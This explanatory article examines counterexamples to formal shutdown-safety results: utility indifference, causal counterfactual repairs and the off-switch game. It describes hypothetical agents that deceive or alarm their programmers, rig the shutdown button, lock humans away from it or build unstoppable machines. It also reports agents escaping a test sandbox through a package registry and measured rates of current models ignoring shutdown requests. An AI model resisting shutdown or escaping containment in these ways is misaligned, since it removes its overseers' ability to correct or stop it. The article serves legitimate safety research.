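# Counterexamples and Hidden Assumptions in Formal AI Safety Arguments

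## What a formal safety claim consists of and how it can fail

AI safety researchers often describe a simplified AI system in mathematical terms and then prove that it would, or would not, accept shutdown, gather power, limit its side effects or learn the behaviour its designers wanted. A theorem, formula or definition offered as part of such an argument is a *formal claim*. A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The theorem can therefore be correct while the safety conclusion that people draw from it is false, either because the premises do not hold for real machines or because a word like "safe" has a different meaning in the theorem than it has for the reader. Several of the field's best-known results have had problems, usually for reasons like these and less often because the proof contained a mistake.

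### Four parts and a warehouse robot

A formal claim has four parts. Definitions set the meaning of its terms, and conditions specify when the result is supposed to hold. The derivation leads from these to the conclusion. The interpretation applies the conclusion to real systems, often in one sentence of an abstract or in someone else's summary.

An invented example shows how each part can go wrong. A warehouse robot earns one point for every hour it works in an eight-hour shift. Pressing its stop button ends its work for the day. The robot can cut the button's wire, but it loses three points if it does. The robot counts as "safe" if it never cuts the wire. Somebody offers a theorem that a robot that always picks the option with the most points on average is safe. Their proof is that a press loses the robot one hour of work, worth one point, while cutting the wire loses it three points, so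 cutting never improves its score. In a press release, they add that robots with this penalty will let people stop them.

The derivation is wrong, because the robot loses all its remaining hours when someone presses the button. Suppose there is an even chance that someone presses it after the first hour. Leaving the wire alone earns 1 + ½ × 7 = 4.5 points on average, and cutting it earns 8 − 3 = 5, so the robot cuts it. This is a *proof error*, meaning that a step does not follow, so the theorem as stated is unproved or, as here, false.

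The theorem becomes true if the fine is raised to nine points, which is more than the robot can earn in a whole shift. But the proof then depends on the length of the shift, which the slogan "a nine-point fine keeps the robot safe" doesn't mention. A robot that works for a month without a break will accept a nine-point fine to protect the hundreds of points it can earn. The shift length is an *omitted condition*, one that is present in the mathematics but missing from the claim as people repeat it.

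Even if the eight-hour shift is kept, the robot can push a crate in front of the button. It loses no points for this and the wire stays intact, so the robot is safe by definition, although nobody can stop it. The fault here is a *mismatched definition*, meaning that the formal term fails to capture the concept it is named after.

Even if the engineers widen the definition, and the fine, to cover every way of blocking the button, the theorem still applies only to a robot that works out the average score of each option and takes the best. A real robot, trained on rewards for moving boxes, may have learned only a habit of moving boxes, and may continue regardless of the fine. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover that robot, so applying it there is an *unsupported interpretation*.

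A *hidden assumption* is a condition that a conclusion needs but that its statement, summary or readers leave out. A *counterexample* is a specific case that either meets the stated conditions but violates the conclusion, as the wire-cutting robot does, or fits a definition but violates its purpose, as the robot with the crate does.

Software can now check every step of a proof written in a formal language, which prevents most proof errors but not the other kinds of failure. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, argue that a safety proof accepted by a program still depends on a sound checker, a consistent underlying theory, adequate definitions, and a model that fits the deployed system. As an example of a model that did not fit, they cite an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped from a closed environment through its package registry,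 the service that fetched software for them. The tests of that environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof that the modelled environment was escape-proof would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

The conditions in a safety claim need not be about the machine. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an AI whose objective leads it to break out of an inner sandbox and press its own shutdown button as soon as it can. An informal theorem in the paper concludes that nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The theorem assumes, among other things, that people will stop building stronger AI once the button is pressed. This is an assumption about companies and governments, and the paper acknowledges that its assumptions are "rather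 strong".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states a limit on how its result should be interpreted. The guarantee is relative to what the predictor believes after seeing its data, and the theorems do not establish whether those data are enough for it to recognise the relevant hazards.

### Utilities, policies and buttons

Most of the disputed theorems describe an agent by what it tries to maximise. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, an *expected utility maximiser* multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The robot's 4.5 and 5 were sums of this kind.

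The standard small model comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. The agent takes a first action a₁. It then makes an observation o, which reveals whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button. Finally it takes a second action a₂, the best one available given what has happened. The expected utility of the first action is

E[U ; a₁] = Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, a₂),

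where p(o ; a₁) is the probability of observing o after a₁. The trouble is already visible in the formula. The agent's first action can change the probability of a press, so the agent may have a reason to change it.

Other results need more than two actions and use a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. State and action together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each state carries a reward. A *policy* is a rule saying which action the agent takes in each situation. Because the process may run for ever, theorists usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth

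R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy makes this total as high as possible on average. Changing only γ, which sets how much later hours count, can change what that policy does. One point an hour forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 points when γ is 0.8 and 100 points when γ is 0.99. If the warehouse robot's shift never ends, the nine-point fine still deters it from cutting the wire at 0.8, because it never has more than 5 points to lose. At 0.99, a one-in-ten chance of an immediate press means an expected loss of 10 points, which is more than the fine, so the robot cuts the wire.

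*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept or assist correction by its operators, including shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

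The *shutdown problem* is a part of this small enough to study mathematically. The task is to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. An agent that values shutdown too little has a reason to keep its programmers from pressing the button, while one that values it too highly has a reason to frighten them into pressing it. Utility indifference, an early proposal, tries to balance these incentives with a correcting term.

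Even this small problem has more than one definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which an agent must shut down on command, must not try to prevent or cause the command, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad narrows the problem to situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown in those situations. An agent that asks to be shut down just before causing such a catastrophe can therefore meet Thorstad's definition but not Thornley's.

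So a proof that one of these agents is hard to build does not by itself prove anything about the other. Thorstad objects that the existing arguments "require substantial additional assumptions and evidence" before they can support worries about existential risk. He does not claim that the theorems are false.

### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Mathematicians had this kind of trouble long before AI safety researchers did. The classic account is *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), by the Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, in which pupils in an imaginary classroom re-enact real nineteenth-century disputes. It was the first of four articles that became the book *Proofs and Refutations* in 1976, after his death (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016).

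The class is studying polyhedra, solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Prisms and pyramids also give 2. Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher treats the polyhedron as a thin rubber skin, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. With one face fewer, V − E + F should now be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total again stays the same. For the single triangle left at the end, the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

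Each step rests on a lemma, a smaller claim that the proof uses. A pupil refutes the last lemma by taking a triangle out of the middle of the network, which removes a face but no edges or vertices. Lakatos calls this a *local counterexample* because it refutes a lemma without necessarily refuting the conjecture. The formula still gives 2 for the cube, so only the proof needs repair.

A *global counterexample* refutes the conjecture itself. The first one in the dialogue is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. The two cubes together have 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The hollow cube is also a local counterexample because, contrary to the first lemma, it can't be stretched flat after one face is removed.

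One pupil refuses to call the hollow cube a polyhedron. The pupil defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It keeps the sentence "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" by redefining one of its words. Two tetrahedra that share an edge form a single surface but give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, so the pupil produces another definition. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) follows the sequence through a star-shaped solid that gives −6 and a picture frame that gives 0, each of which prompts a further redefinition. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as whatever satisfies the formula.

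Another pupil claims the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents, holes or hollows. This is more honest, but the proof doesn't use convexity. The pupil chose it because no convex solid had yet turned out to be a counterexample. The teacher objects that some convex polyhedra could still be exceptions, and that many non-convex ones satisfy the formula.

The teacher's own method is to find the lemma that the counterexample violates and add it to the theorem as a condition. The formula then holds for "simple" polyhedra, those that can lie flat after a face is removed. This version also fails. A small cube on top of a larger one is simple, yet it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, because the larger cube now has a ring-shaped face that a single diagonal does not cut in two. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that every diagonal cuts its face in two.

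A pupil then brings in a cylinder. It has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces, and 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Yet it meets both conditions. It meets the second on a technicality, because a circle has no corners and therefore no diagonals, so there is no diagonal that fails to cut it in two. A defender of the theorem protests that everybody had understood there to be at least one diagonal. Lakatos calls this a *hidden lemma*, an unstated condition on which the proof depends. The pupil replies that before the cylinder appeared, nobody had conceived that the lemma could be false. The pupil seems to have the better argument, and the resulting rule is to make every hidden lemma explicit.

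The choice between these responses matters in practice when the theorem is about safety. If a theorist answers a counterexample by redefining "corrigible", the theorem still holds, but people who have the old meaning in mind remain as confident as before. Restricting the domain helps engineers only if they can tell whether a given system lies inside it. Adding a condition taken from the proof at least gives them something specific to check. A counterexample doesn't always mean abandoning the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Lakatos's cases, something rather like the refuted thesis often survives in a changed form.

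### Arguments about machines that did not exist

The mathematician Lhuilier came upon the hollow cube through a friend's mineral collection, in which some translucent crystals had another crystal inside them. AI safety theorists had no comparable examples to study. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that autonomous systems at or above human general intelligence "do not yet exist", and argued that methods of correction should come before the systems that could resist it. The reasoning is sensible, but it meant that no working system could reveal a bad assumption by failing. Such an assumption could remain in a theorem for years, and only a reader with a counterexample was likely to find it.

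In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and observed how seven current models responded in 63,000 trials. When the models could check whether a request came from their operator, they failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of software-repair tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In separate runs where the models could not check the request, that figure was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0% to 23%.

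These numbers are more relevant to interpretations than to theorems. Nobody has shown that Qwen is an expected utility maximiser, so its refusals neither confirm nor refute a result about expected utility maximisers. They do raise an issue that the three-step model leaves out, because the agent in that model simply observes that the button has been pressed. A deployed agent receives a message and has to decide whether to believe it, and the evidence from Biyani and colleagues suggests that this decision can matter a good deal.

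Disputed theorems are known about because somebody challenged them, so they cannot be used to estimate the field's error rate. That would require a sample chosen without regard to whether anyone had challenged the results. Disputed theorems are also an unreliable guide to which kind of failure is most common, because famous theorems attract people looking for flaws in their assumptions, while a wrong step in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed.

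## Utility indifference and the agent that discounts its own shutdown

Utility indifference was the first technical proposal for the shutdown problem. It compensates an agent for any utility it would lose by being shut down, so that the agent gains nothing by guarding the shutdown button or by pressing it. Soares and colleagues worked out a version in 2015 and found that it removes the most obvious incentives to interfere, but only because the agent plans as though nobody will press the button. They published the counterexamples in the same paper and called the problem "wide-open". The later dispute is about whether anyone can repair the proposal.

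### Why a fixed shutdown reward fails

In the three-step model, the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. Soares and colleagues start from two utility functions. U_N describes the normal task and is only the programmers' first attempt, so they don't fully trust it. U_S rewards a proper shutdown. The aim is to combine them into one utility function that meets five requirements:

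1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It builds subagents (other systems that act for it) and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

A simple combined utility function uses U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 by U_N and leaves a 0.5 chance of shutdown. Deceiving its programmers takes some effort, so it is worth only 9, but it cuts the chance of shutdown to 0.1. If shutdown is worth 0, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the default action and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for deception, so the agent deceives its programmers.

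A larger reward for shutdown helps up to a point. With these numbers, the agent gains by deceiving its programmers whenever shutdown is worth less than 7.75. But if it can also alarm them, an action worth 9 that raises the chance of shutdown to 0.9, it gains by doing so whenever shutdown is worth more than 10.25. The paper's first two theorems prove that such thresholds exist for any action that sacrifices some utility to lower or raise the chance of a press. A reward of 10 works here, but the margin shrinks as manipulation sacrifices less utility. If deception sacrifices 0.1 instead of 1, the agent gains by deceiving at any reward below 9.775. The right reward also changes with the agent's circumstances. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown, and one that suffers a setback may prefer the reward for shutting down.

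Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly easier fix of explicitly penalizing deception, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They compare adding such a penalty to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread.

### The correcting term

The payment therefore has to move with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted a technique that Armstrong presented in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). The agent gets U_N if there is no press, and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one, where f(a₁) is a correction that depends on its first action. They choose f so that both cases are equally good on average:

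E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part is a bonus for what the agent would have achieved without the press. The second subtracts what it expects to get from U_S anyway. Now let p be the chance of a press after a₁. The expected utility of the first action is

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) · E[U_N | no press; a₁] + p · (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)) = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

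The bracket equals E[U_N | no press; a₁] by the choice of f, so p drops out. The default action is now worth 10 and the deception 9, so the agent takes the default. If the button is pressed, the agent's second action cannot change f(a₁), so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

This is a real achievement, because the agent obeys the button and will not give up any U_N, as measured in the cases without a press, to make a press more or less likely. But the final expression contains nothing about what happens after a press. It follows, by the paper's Theorem 5, that until the agent sees the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press it, even if it knows that a press is likely.

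### A button that cancels bad luck

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate the problem. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, and the button press is independent of the coin, E[U_N | no press] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent can instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which raises E[U_N | no press] to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

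The agent still gets tails half the time, but the arm then presses the button, and the correction gives the agent the utility it would expect without a press, which is now the value of heads. The same trick works however unlikely the outcome is. An agent could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for a press unless the ticket wins, and it would value the plan as though the ticket had won.

An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button could commit to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that the programmers press the button for it. If its programmers tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change the programmers. The paper calls such behaviour "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in criticising evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having chosen it would be.

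The proof that the agent gives up nothing to influence the button is correct, but it covers only manipulation that lowers E[U_N | no press]. Deceiving the programmers did lower it, whereas the arm raises it. Soares and colleagues had warned that their formal description of a manipulative action was neither necessary nor sufficient, so anyone who reads the theorem as "the agent won't manipulate" is relying on a definition they had already called inadequate.

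Explanations of the problem can also end up describing a different one. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino game in which pressing a button pays $50, while not pressing it pays $100 if a hidden coin is heads and nothing if it is tails. Once you see tails, you want to press because the payment is out of date, and recalculating it after the coin appears would remove the temptation. In the original paper's example, the payment is up to date, and the agent gains by arranging beforehand for the press to depend on the coin.

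### Machines that ignore the button

The agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this takes a little extra effort, so the project is worth 10 with stoppable machines and 10.01 with unstoppable ones. If someone presses the button, U_S assigns 0 to stoppable machines and minus a million to unstoppable ones.

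An indifferent agent builds the unstoppable machines. The correction for building them is 10.01 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,010.01, which cancels the loss and leaves the agent with 10.01 whether or not the button is pressed. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers whichever action is better if the button is not pressed, however small the gain and however terrible the result if it is. The *Pedagogical Guide* illustrates this with a gambler who divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, knowing that the casino will top up the blue box to match the red. The gambler's only sensible choice is to put all the money in the red box.

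One could have suspected this from the formula, because f contains U_S with a minus sign. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a survey of these proposals, gives the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

Soares and colleagues think the managing of news may be fixable, but that this failure seems harder to fix. Under the fourth requirement, the agent must use some resources to keep shutdown intact, while under the fifth, read strictly, it must behave like a pure U_N-maximiser until the button is pressed. The requirements don't specify how many resources it should use. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown above all else doesn't work either, because it might then use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down.

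### Armstrong's random event

The original version had a feature that the 2015 formula lacks. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns on humanity. The explosion also depends on a random event such as a quantum measurement, which almost always lets it happen. Armstrong adjusts the AI's utility so that worlds where the event comes out that way are worth as much, on average, as worlds with the same history in which it comes out the other way. He then proves that the AI's decisions before the event don't depend on the probabilities. (The proof writes p − 1 where it needs 1 − p, which would be a negative probability, but correcting the slip changes nothing.)

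Summaries sometimes omit the random event. Arbital describes the 2010 report's correction as the difference between the best attainable values of two utility functions. The report has only one utility function, and its correction compares two outcomes of the random event.

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, examined this difference in a 2014 analysis that Armstrong and O'Rourke cite in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). Suppose the shutdown signal travels along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The agent changes its goal only if the button is pressed and the signal gets through, and the correction makes that case worth as much as a press whose signal fails. The agent then gains nothing by using the arm. On heads it gets 10. On tails the arm presses the button, and the agent gets what it would have if the signal had failed after tails, which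 is 0. The average is 5, the same as for watching.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote *Corrigibility*, called the trick with the lottery ticket an "infinite improbability drive", since the agent behaves as if it could make any unlikely event happen. Armstrong's version avoids this problem if the failure of the wire is independent of everything else and the agent can't affect it. Worlds with a failed signal then contain winning tickets and tails in their ordinary proportions, so the agent doesn't overvalue gambles on them. If the agent can tamper with the wire, the problem returns. The agent makes sure the button is pressed and rigs the wire to fail only if its ticket wins, so every world with a failed signal contains a winning ticket.

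Even if the agent cannot touch the wire, it acts as if any signal sent after a press will fail, although the true chance of failure might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. It could therefore offer a businessperson a bet in which it has its own button pressed. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays it ten times as much. Both sides expect to profit, but the agent almost certainly loses everything. Soares and colleagues had briefly noted that Armstrong's version avoids the unstoppable machines but leads to such bad gambles.

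Utility indifference also assumes that a world where the shutdown signal fails is equivalent to one where nobody wanted a shutdown, an assumption Armstrong himself identified. The mathematics works if the two situations are alike, but they aren't, because people whose shutdown button has just failed do not go back to work. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, describes them trying again or panicking. In *The best value indifference method so far*, he adds that the agent may manipulate people to avoid their resistance.

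Armstrong and O'Rourke turn bad betting into a tool called "effective disbelief". They prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some event happens, and which can't affect the event's probability, behaves exactly like an agent that thinks the event impossible. This behavior may be useful, but it seems unsuitable for a machine that handles money.

### Cutting the button's causes

To fix the problem of managing the news, Soares and colleagues suggested replacing conditional probability with counterfactual reasoning. When the agent conditions on "no press", it considers only the worlds in which no press occurs, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. With a causal intervention, written do(no press), the agent instead considers what would happen if something from outside set the button to "unpressed" and left its causes unchanged. Setting the button this way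 doesn't affect the coin, so the arm is again worth 5, minus the cost of building it.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, by Jessica Taylor, turns an idea of Chris Olah's into a rule of this kind. Let q be the chance of a press that the agent's own policy produces. The agent then rates each alternative by

(1 − q) · E[U_N | do(no press); a] + q · E[U_S | do(press); a],

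with q held still. A policy is acceptable if it comes out best by the ratings that it generates itself. Sometimes no single action does, and the agent has to randomise. This rule puts a price on unstoppable machines. If q is 0.1, they gain the agent about 0.01 and cost it 100,000. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed the field's algorithms and credit this approach with making agents prepare for shutdown and avoid subagents that won't obey. They also note that it gives the agent no reason to keep its human properly informed.

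The drawback is that the agent can't learn from signs that a press is coming. A reader of Taylor's post gave this example. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth, say, 3 if a press follows, and a staple is worth 2 if none does. Making paperclips on heads and staples on tails would earn 2.5 on average. Taylor's rule rates that policy at only 1.25, because intervening on the button makes the press independent of the coin. The rule rates always making paperclips at 1.5, so the agent always makes paperclips.

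Another reader thought this was entirely right, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore such effects. That is hard to accept for shutdown, because signs that the button will be pressed are often signs that something has gone wrong, and a good agent would start to wind down. A comment on *Stop button towards a causal solution*, a related proposal, describes an extreme case in which the humans are horrified by what the AI is doing and want it off. The AI locks the doors to the button and explains that their wish has ordinary causes, whereas it cares only about wishes that arise from outside intervention.

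John Wentworth and David Lorell revived the causal approach in *A shutdown problem proposal* (2024). Their agent has two parts, each with a veto. One pursues the normal goal and reasons as if an intervention had set the button to "unpressed", while the other pursues shutdown and reasons as if it had been set to "pressed". The shutdown part would veto building machines that can't be stopped. Wentworth and Lorell say the agent won't actively maintain the button or protect the people who might press it. A commenter adds that the agent would make and lose large bets that the button isn't connected to the human's finger.

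Some objections to the causal version were also mistaken. One commenter on that proposal built a counterexample from a paperclip lottery, then agreed that it relied on ordinary conditioning, which the proposal doesn't use. Armstrong had made a similar mistake in 2017, when he wrote that causal counterfactuals permit improbability drives. Armstrong removed the claim after Taylor pointed out that only the conditional version permits them.

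### Obeying a button that nobody pressed

Armstrong's later methods mostly avoid the bad bets by changing what the agent responds to. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A human checks its decisions 1% of the time, and it loses a point if the check finds a mistake. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, because that earns 0.99 points per customer, while giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.5. The fix is to reward drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which the robot can't influence.

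With a shutdown button based on Armstrong's stratified indifference, the agent follows the goal that humans would have chosen had it taken some default action, such as doing nothing. Taylor observed that people would probably not shut down an AI that did nothing, and asked whether the agent would therefore sometimes ignore the shutdown signal. Armstrong confirmed that it would.

*The best value indifference method so far* describes a different method, which adjusts the weights an agent gives to its possible goals. The agent then bets accurately and gains nothing from lottery tricks. But suppose it arranges for humans to choose shutdown unless a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. If the ticket loses and the humans choose shutdown, the adjustment leaves the agent giving almost equal weight to shutting down and its old task. That breaks the first requirement, and Armstrong concedes that the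 agent may not follow exactly the goal people want.

Indifference methods may also be unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a correcting reward can make an agent pursue one goal until a set time and another afterwards, but they note that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. A reader of *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's catalogue of these methods, asked which of them an AI would choose to keep, but the catalogue doesn't answer that question.

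### An impossibility proof from 2023

A short proof from 2023 gives a general reason why these repairs so often lead to bad bets. It shows that no agent can always satisfy two conditions, "sane pure bets" and "weak indifference", without having circular preferences. "Sane pure bets" means that if the button is equally likely to be pressed under two actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. "Weak indifference" means that if one action is better than another whether or not the button is pressed, the agent prefers it, regardless of how it changes the chance of a press.

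The proof replaces the button with a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Action | Courier visits | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Average |
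|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, and SN to SS. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, and NN to SN, because the first option in each pair pays 0.1 more whoever wins. So the agent prefers NS to NN, NN to SN, SN to SS, and SS to NS.

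The proof is correct, and it applies to the causal repair too. Taylor's rule tells the agent to toss a coin between NN and SS, which average 0.1, when 0.8 is on offer. The 2015 agent fails in the same way: it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses its button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely the press. (Thornley's shutdown theorems are separate results, and start from the agent's preferences.)

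Readers raised several objections. One suggested tossing a coin between NS and SN, which averages 0.8 and gives each country an even chance. That is a sensible way to settle this particular war, but it doesn't remove the circle among the four original actions. Another reader didn't want an agent with a shutdown button to plan for its own benefit after a press, and was content for it to care only about the case where it stays on. The reply was that such an agent would bet a million dollars to win one cent that nobody will press the button.

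A more damaging objection is that sane pure bets may be the wrong requirement. Suppose an AI has to improve human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that works faster and also makes everyone love the AI. Nobody presses the button in either case, and since the chance of a press is the same, the condition requires the AI to prefer the virus. A pure bet can therefore include manipulation, if the button would also have stayed unpressed under the alternative. The theorem still holds, but an agent's failure to meet the condition is less worrying. The theorem also still provides a useful test, since anyone who proposes an indifferent agent should be able to say which bad bets it will take.

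### The claim that a known tweak is enough

One defender of indifference has argued that a known tweak fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If it goes off when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the ten minutes he loses. This amount is calculated from his position and the traffic at that moment, so he never has a reason to interfere with the button.

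This does solve the problem with the arm. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has landed tails, so carrying on would be worth 0, and the compensation brings shutdown to 0 as well. But as Armstrong had noticed in 2010, if the arm never fails, tails without a press has probability zero, so calculating the compensation from a conditional expectation would mean dividing zero by zero. The compensation has to come from a model of what would have happened without the press.

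The defender also says that Bob won't give up even a second to prepare for a change of destination. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button will be pressed, and another route would take one minute longer if it isn't pressed but 15 minutes less if it is. That route saves seven minutes on average, but Bob still takes the direct one. This is a bad bet on the button, as the 2023 proof would lead one to expect, and it is also an instance of Theorem 6. The claim therefore holds for the first three requirements of 2015 but fails for the fourth. Bob loses only a few minutes, but an agent that writes software for heavy machinery would leave the machines running when it was shut down.

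## The off-switch game and the conditions for deferring to a human

Utility indifference tries to make an agent not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In the off-switch game, the agent instead has a reason to want the button to work, because the person who controls it knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a robot that is unsure what a human wants will let the human switch it off if the human decides rationally. Later authors accepted the proof but found that the robot often stops deferring when those conditions are removed.

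### Why the robot asks first

The robot can take an action worth U to the human at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The game is a small example of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows, so the machine must infer it from the human's behaviour. Researchers now often call such games *assistance games*.

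A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting earns E[max(U, 0)] on average. A robot that doesn't ask has to make the same choice whatever U turns out to be, so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or less than 0 either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

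Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad.

This works only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting would yield sometimes U and sometimes 0, which on average can't be better than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifferent agents of 2015, which gain nothing from leaving the button to a human.

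A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more readily but is worse at choosing what to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting then earns an expected 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 2 the robot earns by acting at once, so the robot stops asking.

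The 2016 paper analysed human error, using the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. In the paper's model, the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. Mistakes are therefore most common when little is at stake. The robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) later simplified the condition for deferring, showing that the robot defers if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 10, for example, the robot defers on actions it expects to be worth between −5 and 5. It takes better ones without asking and switches itself off rather than propose worse ones.

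A robot that is certain of U defers only if the human never errs. The paper's proof of this swaps two cases of a formula, so that as printed the robot would never have a reason to avoid asking. The proof of the second theorem contains a similar swap. Neither error affects the results.

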